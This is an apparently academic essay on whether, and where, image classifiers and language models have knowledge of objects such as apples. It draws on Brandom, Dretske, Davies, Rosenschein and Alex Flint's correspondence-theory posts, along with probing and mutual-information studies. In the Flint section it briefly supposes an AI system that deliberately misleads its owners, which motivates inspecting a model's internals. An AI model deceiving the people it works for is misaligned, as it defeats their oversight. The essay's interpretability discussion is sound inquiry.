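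Nelson (2020), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, keeps Brandom's standard but argues that at least one parrot met it. Alex was an African grey whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained and tested over thirty years. He learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours and five shapes, and made up some of them himself, such as "banerry" for an apple. Nelson concedes that naming the colour of a key wouldn't satisfy Brandom. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with trees in them, but most philosophers don't conclude that they have the concept of a tree.

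Nelson argues that numbers are different because, as the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out, "How many?" has no answer until one knows what to count. A pack of cards is one pack but fifty-two cards, so anyone who answers has to connect a number with a kind of thing. In early tests Alex gave the right number for groups of up to six objects 78.9 per cent of the time. Pepperberg later reversed the task by showing him a mixture of objects and asking, for example, what colour the group of five was. He was right 87.9 per cent of the time. When no group had five members, he began to answer "none" without being trained to do so. The reversal matters because some young children can say how many marbles there are but fail when asked to hand over that many.

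Brandom could reply that Alex grasped too few connections. Nelson answers that any threshold between "some" and "all" needs a better defence than pointing to what human adults can do. That seems fair, and the tests are good evidence that Alex did more than attach sounds to sights. They are weaker evidence that he gave and asked for reasons, because nobody asked him to defend an answer. Nelson reports that when a trainer wrongly scolded one of Pepperberg's birds for a correct answer, the bird would repeat it. That may be the closest Alex came to defending an answer, though Nelson is describing the birds in general.

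### Knowledge gained from a task

Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul (2024) set a lower standard than Brandom's. In *From Task Structures to World Models*, they grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which is gained by using next-word prediction as an instrument. Ordinary human knowledge, which they call "worldly knowledge", involves world models, which are structured internal representations of things in the world and how they behave. They think a language model could acquire worldly knowledge to some degree, depending on a trade-off between the demands of its task and the resources needed to build a world model.

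The distinction between instrumental and worldly knowledge was drawn for language models, but it also applies to vision. An image classifier's task is to predict labels, so its instrumental knowledge of apples would be whatever it has learned from telling them apart from the other categories. That knowledge would be real but narrow, and the parrot would have it too. Worldly knowledge of apples would require something like a model of a solid object with a skin and a core, which rolls when pushed and turns brown after someone bites it. A system with such a model could work out how an apple will look from below, or what will happen to it on a sloping table. Labelling photographs requires little of this knowledge, so training on labels does little to make a network acquire it.

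Requiring a world model is different from Brandom's requirement, because a crow or an infant might have a good model of how apples roll and fall without being able to give a reason for anything. The world-model requirement therefore allows for animal knowledge, and it suggests testing machines on whether they can predict what the object will do instead.

### Tacit knowledge

Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge concerns what causes a system's answers, and it requires neither reasons nor a model of the world. Budding places it between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to one. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down inside it and the system looks it up, as the expert system Cyc does with its database. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, whatever produces them. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that the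 rule correctly describes and that produces the answers, although nobody could simply read the rule off that structure.

Davies sets three constraints, which Budding explains with a small imaginary network. It completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires that the inputs and outputs stand for something. The word "Paris" and sentences about the Eiffel Tower do so by ordinary convention.

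The main constraint is *causal systematicity*, which requires a single mechanism to explain all the inputs and outputs that follow one pattern of meaning. A network meets this constraint for a given pattern if, for example, it uses one shared mechanism to get from three differently worded sentences about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", but not if it has memorised each sentence separately. An intervention can distinguish these cases even when the answers are identical, because altering a shared mechanism changes the answer to every sentence about the tower, while altering one memorised sentence leaves the others unchanged.

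*Syntactic structure* requires all inputs with the same meaning to have a common property that causes the shared mechanism to process them. ("Syntactic" here refers to physical properties of the input, not grammar.) For example, the same unit could be active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower.

Davies himself concluded in 1990 that typical neural networks fail the last constraint. They represent a word by a pattern over many units, and the pattern shifts with the context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" has a different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", and no single property is common to all the cases. Budding thinks requiring a common property is too strict. In a modern language model, the patterns for similar meanings are close together though not identical, and Budding argues that this is enough for them to go through the same processing.

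For causal systematicity, Budding relies on an experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng and colleagues. They corrupted a language model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. They then altered the weights of one such MLP so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change mostly carried over to rewordings of the sentence and mostly did not affect unrelated facts, as one would expect if the model used one mechanism for the fact.

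The evidence is suggestive at best, and Budding calls it preliminary. Both effects fell short of 100 per cent. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits at the place identified in the first step. The fact may therefore be spread over several layers, and a successful edit is poor evidence of where it was stored.

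Neither Davies nor Budding applies the three constraints to a system that classifies photographs, but we can try. Semantic description is easy because the photograph shows an apple and the output stands for one, at least to anyone who has the table of categories.

Every classifier meets one version of the causal systematicity constraint. All the photographs that ViT-Base labels "apple" get their score from the same 768 weights in the classification head, and changing those weights would affect them all. The same is true of the final step in the classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag. It is more informative to examine the processing before that step. The horse classifier relied on the tag in some pictures and on show-jumping hurdles in others, so no single mechanism corresponded to "horse". A classifier would come closer to meeting the constraint if apples in orchards, apples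 in bowls and halved apples all engaged one mechanism, and if disabling it removed the label "apple" from all of them while pears kept theirs.

The table that lists every possible photograph with its label fails Davies's condition, because each picture has its own entry and changing one entry affects no other picture. Davies's account therefore distinguishes the table from a network with identical outputs, although no test of their outputs could.

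The requirement of syntactic structure is hard to apply to a vision system. Two photographs of apples may have no pixel value in common, and the first step of a vision transformer, which multiplies each patch by a matrix, does little to make them more alike. Pictures of the same kind of thing become easier to group only after many layers, as the falling error of Alain and Bengio's probes illustrates. So the network could meet even Budding's weaker version of the requirement only in its deep layers. By then it has done most of the work of recognising the apple, and it is hard to say which part of the network recognises the common property and which part responds to it.

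If a classifier passed, it would tacitly know a rule that connects a certain look with the label "apple". That is more than the lookup table has, but it is not the concept of an apple. Budding notes that a speaker can tacitly know a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it. Some philosophers refuse to call such states knowledge, both for this reason and because such states serve one narrow purpose, while a belief can be put to many uses. Budding keeps the word "knowledge" mainly because it is established. A sceptic could say "causal structure" instead and explain what the system does equally well.

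### Reading "grows on trees" from a photograph

The philosophical accounts leave open whether a vision encoder's activations group apples with other things that grow on trees, even though the encoder never outputs that apples do. The probing study by Oneata and colleagues, cited earlier for what training adds to the weights, is the most direct test of this.

Their attributes come from a psychological experiment in which people wrote down whatever they associated with a word. Such lists have gaps because people leave out what seems too obvious or unimportant to mention. In the original lists, for example, tigers have teeth but cats do not. The researchers dropped rare attributes and merged near-duplicates, which reduced 2,524 attributes to 278. Using GPT-4o's answers for all 1,854 kinds of object raised the number listed as tasting good from 28 to 335. For ten attributes, the researchers compared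 GPT-4o's answers with the original human ones and found that it had kept between 94 and 100 per cent of the human answers. This check can reveal what GPT-4o missed but not what it wrongly added.

The researchers scored each linear probe by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of the true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

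From this they subtracted the F1 that a probe would be expected to get by randomly guessing "yes" as often as the property applies. The remainder is F1 selectivity. For "tastes good", which applies to 335 of 1,854 objects, guessing would score about 18 points.

Oneata and colleagues used a second set of attributes that came entirely from people. For 155 of the objects, participants had rated 65 aspects of experience, such as brightness, pain and sound, on a seven-level scale. The score for this set is the typical size of the probe's error, so lower is better. The table gives both results for some of the systems they tested.

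| System | Training material | F1 selectivity | Error on human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 4 billion images with text | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | Text only | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| Swin-V2 | 14 million images, no labels | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| Max ViT | 14 million labelled images | 43.3 | 0.84 |
| ViT-MAE | 1.3 million images, no labels | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| Max ViT | 1.3 million labelled images (ImageNet-1K) | 29.0 | 1.37 |
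| SigLIP with random weights | None | 15.4 | 1.43 |

Swin-V2's score is the most surprising. It learned only to fill in missing patches of photographs, without any words or category labels. Yet its activations predict the attributes better than several older systems that represent each word by the words that appear near it in text. The best of those systems scored 44.1. Vision encoders also did well on attributes one would expect to learn from books, such as what a thing is for or where it grows.

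The classifier trained on ImageNet-1K predicts human ratings only slightly better than the untrained network. In both pairs of networks trained on the same number of images, the one trained without labels predicted the ratings better. Oneata and colleagues suggest that labels may harm this kind of learning. That would make sense if a network trained to separate a thousand categories discards what they have in common. But the networks in each pair also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show whether labels caused the difference.

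Gemma was given text, and its activations for each word were averaged over ten sentences containing that word. It did as well as SigLIP, and the better image and text systems tended to do well or badly on the same attributes. "Is a mammal" was the easiest attribute for all of them, and "comes in different sizes" was the hardest. So pictures and text seem to lead to a similar grouping of objects.

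### From attributes to inferences

A probe's score is easy to overrate when the attribute follows the boundaries of a larger category. The probe for "tastes good", for example, may detect only food. Suppose that 400 of the objects were food, including all 335 that taste good. A probe that labelled all the food, and nothing else, as "tastes good" would have 100 per cent recall and 84 per cent precision, for an F1 of 91, without detecting anything about taste. "Eats grass" raises the same problem with animals.

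Oneata and colleagues measured how far this could explain their results. For each attribute, they counted how many of the objects that have it fall into one larger category, and compared that with the probe's score. The correlation was 0.56 for SigLIP and 0.54 for Gemma, so category membership could account for roughly a third of the variation in scores between attributes, and the problem is no worse for pictures than for text. A stricter test would check whether a probe can separate good-tasting food from bad-tasting food, or would use attributes shared by objects in different categories. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) used such attributes to test word representations, and found that they could reliably predict "is dangerous", which applies to both tigers and firearms.

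Another way to compare networks with people is to ask which objects each treats as similar. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) reduces these similarities to a small number of underlying dimensions. According to Oneata and colleagues' summary, the main dimensions overlap, but networks rely more on appearance and less on meaning than people do, and they use many visual cues that people can't interpret. Such a network might place an apple near a red ball, whereas a person would place it near a banana. Mahner and colleagues compared single images, while Oneata and colleagues averaged over many photographs of each object. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to one picture, which may partly explain why Oneata and colleagues' encoders look closer to human concepts.

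Brandom would not accept any of these scores as evidence of inference. When a probe goes from the activations for an apple to "grows on trees", the probe makes that step, and the encoder is like the parrot, whose listeners draw the conclusions. The scores do show that the encoder arranges objects in a way that makes the step easy, even for objects the probe wasn't trained on. An untrained network or a list of arbitrary codes would not make it easy, so a system that did reason about apples could make good use of such an encoder.

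Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, uses a more lenient standard, by which a network has some of the meaning of "cat" if it represents some of the relevant connections, such as that cats are animals and have fur. He finds evidence of this in a network trained to recognise scenes. It developed a unit for aeroplanes without being trained to detect them, because aeroplanes help to identify both airfields and hangars. Here the network itself connects aeroplanes with those scenes. But we can only tell what the unit stands for by looking at the image regions that activate it, and as Räz points out, a region that contains an aeroplane also contains a tube with wings. A set of examples doesn't determine a meaning, and this also applies to the photographs of apples used to train a probe.

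Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reports that the philosopher Florian Boge uses the term "functional concept proxies" for what such networks may have instead of concepts. A proxy can stand in for a concept in inferences in certain settings, but it does not capture the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. Freiesleben treats having a concept as an ability that comes in degrees, like that of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. On that view, there need be no sharp line between a proxy and a concept. A proxy for "apple" would come steadily closer to what Brandom demands if it worked in more and more settings and if altering it changed the system's answers about fruit, trees and taste together. Probes cannot show this, because they may read information that the system never uses.

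## Whether carrying information is enough

A gauge carries information about the world although it has no concepts and cannot give reasons. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on this fact. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he defines knowledge as belief caused by information, partly so that a frog, a rat or his dog could know things without having to justify them. If he is right, a vision system might know that a photograph shows an apple without meeting Brandom's standard. But many things carry information about the apple, including the raw pixels and the table it stood on, so the theory also has to explain why the knowledge is in one place rather than in all of them.

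### Dretske's definition of information

A signal r carries the information that a thing s has the property F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k stands for what the receiver already knows. Take the eight objects from the earlier example and a unit that is active only for the four fruits. When the unit is active, the object is certain to be a fruit, so the activation carries that information. It doesn't carry the information that the object is an apple, because the probability of an apple is only one in four. For a receiver who already knows that the object isn't a pear, a lemon or an orange, the same activation does carry the information that it is an apple.

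Mutual information is an average over all the signals a source might send, and Dretske thinks an average can give the number of bits but not what they are about. His definition gives the content of one signal on one occasion, and that content has to be true. He says false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. So a photograph of a wax apple can't carry the information that there is an apple in front of the camera.

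The connection between signal and fact must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not of the room next door, even if the two happen to be equally warm, because its reading would stay the same if the other room cooled down. Similarly, the copyright tag on the PASCAL horse photographs doesn't carry information about horses, because no law connects the two.

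Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that an object is red (probability 0.91) and that it is round (0.91) but not that it is red and round, since the probability of both together may be below 0.9. Second, information could be lost along a chain of signals even if each step met the threshold. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. This would violate a rule he names the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy should lose nothing. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Nobody knows that a ball drawn blindly from a bag is red just because 94 of the 100 balls in it are.

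For a belief to be knowledge, the information has to cause it. Dretske imagines a friend who has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. You know that your friend has arrived if that pattern makes you believe it. But if any knock would have convinced you, you don't know it, because the loudness caused your belief and the pattern, which carried the information, made no difference.

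The classifier that relied on the tag clearly fails this condition. In the photograph that Lapuschkin and colleagues edited, the animal's outline carried the information that there was a horse, but the tag caused the classifier's answer. Applying Goldman's reliabilism to this case would first require choosing a range of photographs over which to measure the classifier's reliability.

### A classifier that makes mistakes

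Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of the eight objects, all equally common. It labels 93 per cent of each kind correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly, so it labels 1 per cent of each of the other kinds "apple", including pears and bricks. Its labels carry 2.44 of the possible 3 bits of mutual information. But when it returns "apple", the probability that the photograph shows an apple is 0.93, so by Dretske's definition the label doesn't carry the information that it shows one. The label doesn't even carry the information that the object isn't a brick, because the classifier sometimes labels bricks "apple" too.

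Dretske expected critics to object that, on his account, almost nothing is ever known. He replies that every measurement takes some things for granted. An engineer who describes a voltmeter as free of noise assumes that its spring won't suddenly weaken and that no prankster has tampered with the leads. Dretske calls these fixed assumptions the channel conditions and treats the probability that they fail as 0. Without them nothing would carry information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if dust and air molecules counted as things inside it.

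The reply works for mistakes that have an identifiable cause. If the classifier fails only in the dark or on wax fruit, we can make daylight and real fruit part of the channel conditions, and the label "apple" then carries its information in full. But the largest SigLIP 2 model misclassifies 15 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs, and these come from the same collection as the ones it gets right. To exclude them all, we would have to define the channel conditions as the conditions under which the model is right, and then every classifier's labels would carry their information in full.

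Dretske grants that what we treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. The psychologist Nick Chater (1989) presses this point in his doctoral thesis, *Information and Information Processing*. He argues that things carry information only relative to a chosen idealisation, by which he means a decision about which states of the world are possible and how they are connected. That brings back the problem of Henry and the barns, since someone still has to decide whether façades, or wax apples, are among the possibilities.

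A better defence of the erring classifier comes from Dretske's remark about gullible people. Someone who believes whatever he hears, including that there are three elephants in the yard, can still know they are there when he sees them himself. His belief doesn't carry information to anybody else, because he might have got it from anyone, but on this occasion the right information caused it. So the incoming signal must give the fact a probability of 1, but the resulting belief need not. If features of the photograph guarantee that the object is an apple, and those features cause the label, then on Dretske's account a classifier could know that it is an apple even if it sometimes calls a brick an apple for an unrelated reason. It could not know this if bricks and apples get the label through the same features, because those features don't guarantee that the object is an apple. To find out which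 is the case, one has to look at how the network produces the label.

To count as knowing, the classifier must also have something like a belief. Dretske requires that learning has given an internal structure the role of carrying certain information, so that if the structure occurs without the corresponding fact, it counts as a false belief. A trained network might meet this requirement more easily than Brandom's.

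### The photograph and the label

If the photograph already carries the information that it shows an apple, what does the network contribute? Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, answers by using the words "analog" and "digital" in an unusual way. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in analog form if it does.

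A photograph of a red apple in a white bowl carries the information that the fruit is an apple, but it does so in analog form, meaning that it can't convey this without also conveying the apple's colour, its size and which way the stalk points. The label "apple" leaves out those details. At 224 by 224 pixels with one byte per colour value, the photograph can hold about 1.2 million bits, while a label from a list of 1,000 can hold about ten.

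Dretske illustrates the conversion of information from analog to digital form with a speedometer connected to a buzzer. The pointer distinguishes 100 speeds, so it carries about 6.6 bits. The buzzer has four tones that tell a learner driver which gear to use. The tone for speeds from 25 to 49 miles an hour carries only two bits, because it narrows 100 possibilities to 25. It sounds the same at 32 as at 43, so the system treats these speeds as the same for the purpose of choosing a gear. For Dretske, recognition consists in treating different things as the same, so a machine that passed on all the information it received would not recognise anything.

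The same holds for learning. A child who can't yet tell a daffodil from other flowers may have sharper eyes than her short-sighted teacher. Dretske writes that the child needs a different way of coding the information she already gets, not more information about the flower. Training likewise changes how a network codes the photograph of the apple, which is identical before and after.

Dretske's account describes well what a classifier does, but it doesn't locate the knowledge. On a strict reading, a layer holds "apple" in digital form only if it carries no other information about the object. The last layers of CLIP fail that test, because probes can still recover from them a word printed on the picture. Only the final choice of a label would pass, and it would be odd to say that the system first recognises the apple when it picks the largest number from a list. On a looser reading, the boundary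 can go almost anywhere. Chater argues that one can move Dretske's line between perception and cognition nearly at will by varying the idealisation. He prefers to describe information processing as turning information from an unusable form into a usable one, and whether a form is usable depends on the abilities of whatever uses it.

### Rosenschein's definition for machines

Computer scientists arrived at a similar definition in the 1980s for practical reasons. Many held that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact, or can derive one by logic from other stored sentences. Deriving sentences takes time, which a robot in motion may not have. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal theories of knowledge in AI and robotics*, contrasted this view with the situated-automata approach, which defines knowledge by how the machine's states relate to its surroundings. On this approach,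 a component in a given state knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with that state.

A component can know something without containing sentences that express it. Rosenschein and Kaelbling built a program called Ruler that designs circuits from facts. Given "whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining" and "whenever it is raining, the ground is wet", Ruler designs a circuit with an output that is on only if the ground is wet. When it is on, the output knows that the ground is wet, though nothing in the circuit resembles a statement about rain.

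The definition suits the question about components particularly well because it was made to apply to a machine's parts as well as to the whole machine. *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) treats each component of a machine as an agent, down to single logic gates, and follows the flow of information among them. In a vision network, the unit that is active only for the four fruits knows, when active, that the object is a fruit. A unit that was active only for apples would know, when active, that the object is an apple.

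If carrying information were enough for knowledge, a logic gate would also know everything that follows logically from what it knows, including every theorem of arithmetic, since a theorem is true in every situation. Few people would say that of a logic gate, so "knows" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary use. Whether a system knows something in this sense also depends on facts outside the system. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, found that the formal properties of this kind of knowledge depend in subtle ways on what one assumes about the system. In a world without wax fruit, an active apple unit knows there is an apple. If wax fruit is possible and would activate the unit, the unit doesn't know this even when the apple is real, although every number in the network is the same.

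*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes an attempt to build a version with probabilities, which would be less strict. Combining components was difficult because something may be highly probable given the state of one component and highly improbable given the states of the others, as when one unit responds to a red, round object and another to a rubber valve. To deal with this, the project had the designer specify limits within which a probability must stay whatever the other components add. The project also applied the theory to existing vision algorithms that match the features of a stored model to those of an image. This clarified the algorithms' logic but did not show how to extend them to less restricted scenes.

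### Flint's search for knowledge in matter

Rosenschein's designers knew what their circuits were for, but someone who studies a trained network doesn't know what its parts are for and may have no idea where to look. Alex Flint's 2021 series starts from that position. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) imagines a closed shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. Someone points to a region inside it and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint wants a test of the claim that uses only the container's physical state, without assuming beforehand that some part of it is an agent or a computer.

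Flint's motive is safety. A robot vacuum cleaner might learn a lot about the psychology of the people it lives with, and its owners would want to know what it had learned before it acted on it. Asking won't help if the system deliberately misleads them, so Flint hopes to determine what it knows by examining its internals. He tries several definitions of knowledge in the series and rejects them all.

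Resemblance is the most natural test for knowledge, but it fails for a map stored as a computer file, which has no visible likeness to the coast and is no worse a map for that. The test works better for a ship's paper chart, which would gain knowledge as it came to look more like the coast, and the likeness could be measured by comparing the two point by point. In a vision network, the test would wrongly place the knowledge in the pixels, because they look like an apple, while the 768 numbers that produce the label look like nothing in particular.

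Mutual information works for the stored map because it doesn't depend on how a region encodes what it carries. Flint puts a computer with a camera into the container and programs it to find a certain object and record where it is. Measuring mutual information takes many runs with the object in different places, because a single state has no probabilities. Over these runs, the computer's memory comes to vary with the object's position, and the mutual information rises, as it should.

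The light that enters the camera also falls on the computer's case, where each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond in the metal. Over time these changes leave a microscopic imprint that depends on where the object is. The mutual information between the imprint and the object's position may be as high as it is for the computer's memory. By this definition, the case knows where the object is, and so does the wall of the container. A rock in orbit would likewise know about human affairs, because light from the Earth keeps leaving traces of them on it. Flint concludes that knowledge requires information, but that information nobody can access or use is not yet knowledge.

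Flint next tries to exclude the case by requiring a digital abstraction layer, which groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a memory cell, many arrangements of electrons count as "high" and many others as "low", and an engineer can predict what the computer will do next from the highs and lows alone. The definition counts only mutual information between such groups and the surroundings, so it includes the memory but excludes the case, whose imprint belongs to no such grouping.

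But a recorder that stores every image from its camera also qualifies, and it has at least as much information about its surroundings as a machine that builds a model from the same images. If the machine then deletes the images and keeps the model, it has less information than before. Flint finds it strange to call this a loss of knowledge, because a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology is far more worrying than one with a disk full of video. The recorder is a good stand-in for a vision network's input. For such a network, the third definition adds nothing to the second, because the pixel values and every layer's activations are already digital.

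### Replies in defence of mutual information

Some readers accepted the strange cases. Replying to Flint, the commenter duck_master argued that the rock does know about human affairs if one considers it in full quantum detail. Considered as an ordinary stone, it knows only roughly what it is made of and where it has cracked. On this view, what an object knows depends on how much detail one describes it in. Another reader asked how an object could then ever lack knowledge, and duck_master answered that an object always knows something but may not know a particular fact.

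This view is consistent, and it would suit someone who wants a theory of the whole universe, but it doesn't help us find which part of the system knows about the apple. If the camera, the table and all twelve layers know that there is an apple, learning that layer nine knows it doesn't set that layer apart. Flint made a similar reply, saying that he was looking for information a system is ready to act on. duck_master eventually partly agreed and proposed that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough. His example of the opposite was a computer that records everything it sees as cryptographic hashes, scrambled codes that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. Flint doubted that simplicity was the answer, because notches on a piece of wood that record the moon's path are simple, but a textbook of mechanics gives its reader far more power to act.

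Another commenter thought mutual information was a good place to start because it is so basic. One could add conditions later, and call information accessible to the extent that it helps an object reach some goal. Flint pointed out that this requires an account of goals.

A more technical objection is that noise removes the case's information about the object. In a cipher called the one-time pad, the sender combines each bit of the message with a random bit from a secret key, writing 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Without the key, the result carries exactly zero bits about the message. Similarly, lamps, heat and moving air act on the computer's case along with the light from the object, and an observer who can't account for them may be unable to recover the object's position from the final state of the metal. Mutual information would then correctly imply that the case doesn't know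 where the object is.

Noise erases all the information only if it is as random as the key. If it flips each bit with a probability of 10 per cent, 0.53 bits of information remain for every original bit, and a piece of metal has an enormous number of atoms in which faint traces could add up. Another reader suggested measuring less precisely, so that the imprint on the case vanishes while the computer's memory, which is built to withstand small disturbances, keeps its information. This separates the case from the memory, but there is no such noise inside a network. The same photograph gives the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

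The one-time pad also shows that components can carry information together that none of them carries alone. The scrambled message carries no information about the original, and neither does the key, but together they carry all of it. Two units could encode "apple" in the same way, by differing when the image shows an apple and agreeing when it doesn't. Someone who measured each unit separately would find zero bits of information about apples in either.

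### Why the measure never favours a later layer

Let A be the activations of one layer and B those of the next, and let X be the object in the photograph, as before. One can split the information that both layers together carry about X in two ways:

I(X;A,B) = I(X;A) + I(X;B|A)

I(X;A,B) = I(X;B) + I(X;A|B)

The term I(X;B|A) is what B adds for someone who already has A. The network computes B from A and the fixed weights alone, so B adds nothing and the term is zero. That leaves

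I(X;A) = I(X;B) + I(X;A|B)

and since mutual information is never negative, I(X;A) is at least as large as I(X;B). This is the data processing inequality that Alain and Bengio discussed. The reason behind it is simple: whatever someone could work out from B, they could also work out from A, by calculating B first.

The argument holds for the step from the pixels to the first layer and for every pair of neighbouring layers, so the amount of information about the object cannot increase from the pixels onwards. In the example with eight objects, the pixels carry 3 bits if the photographs are clear enough to settle which object they show, while the label from the classifier that is right 93 per cent of the time carries 2.44 bits. Anyone who looked for the knowledge where mutual information is highest would find it in the image file, before the network has processed it.

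Rosenschein's definition gives the same result without using probabilities. If the network computes B from A, then every situation compatible with the exact state of A is also compatible with the resulting state of B. Whatever is true in all the situations compatible with B's state is therefore true in all those compatible with A's. So under this definition, an earlier layer knows everything that a later layer knows, and the pixels know everything that any layer knows.

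The inequality compares whole layers. A single unit late in the network may well carry more information about apples than a single early unit, but measuring mutual information won't reliably identify an apple unit, because activations are stored so precisely. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, enough in principle to give nearly every one of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs its own value. An observer with unlimited computing power and a table of those values could then name the category from almost any unit, even if the unit had nothing to do with that category. To distinguish between units using mutual information, one has to round their activations, and the result depends on how coarsely one rounds.

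### Defining and estimating it in a real network

Dretske's idea that recognition discards information suggests another use for the measure, which is to find the layer that has discarded the most information about the photograph while keeping what is needed for the label. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed something close to this in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). In small networks, they saw the information a layer carried about its input rise early in training and then fall. They called this fall compression and took it to be the reason networks do well on new examples.

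In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) traced the compression largely to the networks' units, which used a function that flattens out near −1 and +1. To estimate the information, researchers divide each activation's range into bins and count the values in each. As training makes the weights larger, more activations end up close to −1 or +1 and share a bin, which looks like a loss of information. With the more common units that don't flatten out at the top, Saxe and colleagues generally found no compression, and the networks still did well on new examples.

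Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the mutual information between input and layer is usually not worth estimating in a network without randomness. If the input can vary continuously, the mutual information is typically infinite. If the input is one of a finite collection of photographs and each produces different activations, the layer identifies the photograph exactly. For 1.3 million equally likely photographs, the mutual information is then 20.3 bits in both the first layer and the last, before and after training. Such a layer also identifies the photograph's category for an observer who has a list of the photographs and their labels, whether or not the network has been trained.

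According to Goldfeld and colleagues, the bins had measured clustering. During training, the activations for pictures of the same category move closer together, so they fall into the same bins more often. This change is real and interesting, but it is a change in the distances between activations, and mutual information does not depend on those distances as long as no two activations coincide.

Goldfeld and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the output of every unit, which makes mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. However, the number of samples needed to estimate it grows exponentially with the number of units, and one layer of ViT-Base has 151,296 activations. Its value also depends on the amount of noise. An observer can tell an activation of 0.12 from one of 0.14 when there is little noise, but not reliably when there is more. Nothing in an ordinary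 network fixes that amount, so the researcher has to decide how precisely the observer can read the activations before measuring mutual information.

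## Information that can be extracted with limited effort

Mutual information measures what an observer could learn with unlimited computation. In a comment on Flint's series, a reader named Lorenzo proposed a definition that limits the observer's effort. The knowledge about X in a region is the number of yes/no questions about X that an observer with access to the region can confidently answer, starting with no exposure to X and using a fixed amount of effort. Lorenzo suggested that this count might one day show whether a computer vision system has knowledge of an object it classifies, such as an apple, and which part of the system contains that knowledge.

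The limit on effort deals with the cases that troubled Flint. The computer's case may carry an imprint of the object's position, but decoding it would take enormous effort, so its question count is close to zero. The same is true of the rock in orbit. A disk full of video has a high count only for a person who can watch the video. Because the count depends on both the region and the observer, on this view a ship's chart knows nothing by itself, although a sailor who has it can answer more questions about the coast.

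Flint thought the limit on effort was right and illustrated it with four sources of chemical knowledge: a textbook, the journal papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the apparatus that produced the data. Someone with the apparatus could answer the most questions, since they could produce the data, write the papers and compile the textbook themselves. Someone with only the textbook could answer the fewest, but with the least effort. Another reader described knowledge as crystallised computation, meaning work that someone has already done and stored.

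An observer who can run the whole vision network can get from the pixels every answer available from a later layer or the label, and many more. An observer who can only add up a few hundred numbers can tell from a late layer, but not from the pixels, whether the object is a fruit. The number of questions an observer can answer from a component therefore depends on how much effort the observer can spend, and the component that yields more answers at one level of effort may yield fewer at another.

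### Which questions, and how blank an observer

Flint asked Lorenzo how to define effort and how to give more weight to useful questions. Lorenzo had already noticed that counting questions is a problem because there are endlessly many, such as whether an apple weighs less than 10 kilograms, less than 10.1, or less than 10.2. Lorenzo therefore proposed grouping the questions into classes, or fixing a pool of questions and reporting the fraction the observer can answer.

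A fixed pool of questions can still be repetitive. In the earlier example of eight objects, the activity of a unit that is active only for the four fruits determines the answers to "Is it a fruit?", "Does it grow on a tree?" and "Can you eat it?". The three answers are always the same for these objects, so together they provide only one bit of information. To correct for this, one can put the questions in order and credit a component only for reducing the uncertainty that remains after the earlier answers. The second and third questions then add nothing, and neither does asking whether an object weighs less than 10.1 kilograms once it is known to weigh less than 10.

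Questions can be trivial even after correcting for overlap between them. The pixels of the apple photograph can be used to answer about 38 million questions like "Is the red value at this spot above 200?", one for each combination of 150,528 values and 255 thresholds. Answering each question requires reading only one number. Even after correcting for overlap, the pixels hold far more bits than any label. If all questions counted equally, the image file would again score highest, however little effort the observer could spend.

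Flint's example of a useful question was which series of reactions will produce a particular molecule. It is useful because somebody wants the molecule. A cook, a fruit grower and a customs officer would draw up different pools of questions about an apple, and no definition of knowledge determines which pool to use. A question count therefore depends on its purpose, which is acceptable as long as whoever reports the count also states the pool. The probing study by Oneata and colleagues, which uses a pool of 278 attributes, comes close to such a count.

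A blank observer, who has never come across apples and knows nothing about the network, can't read anything from a list of 768 activations without a key that connects the numbers with answers. A probe gets this key from labelled examples of X, and some of its answers may come from that exposure to X.

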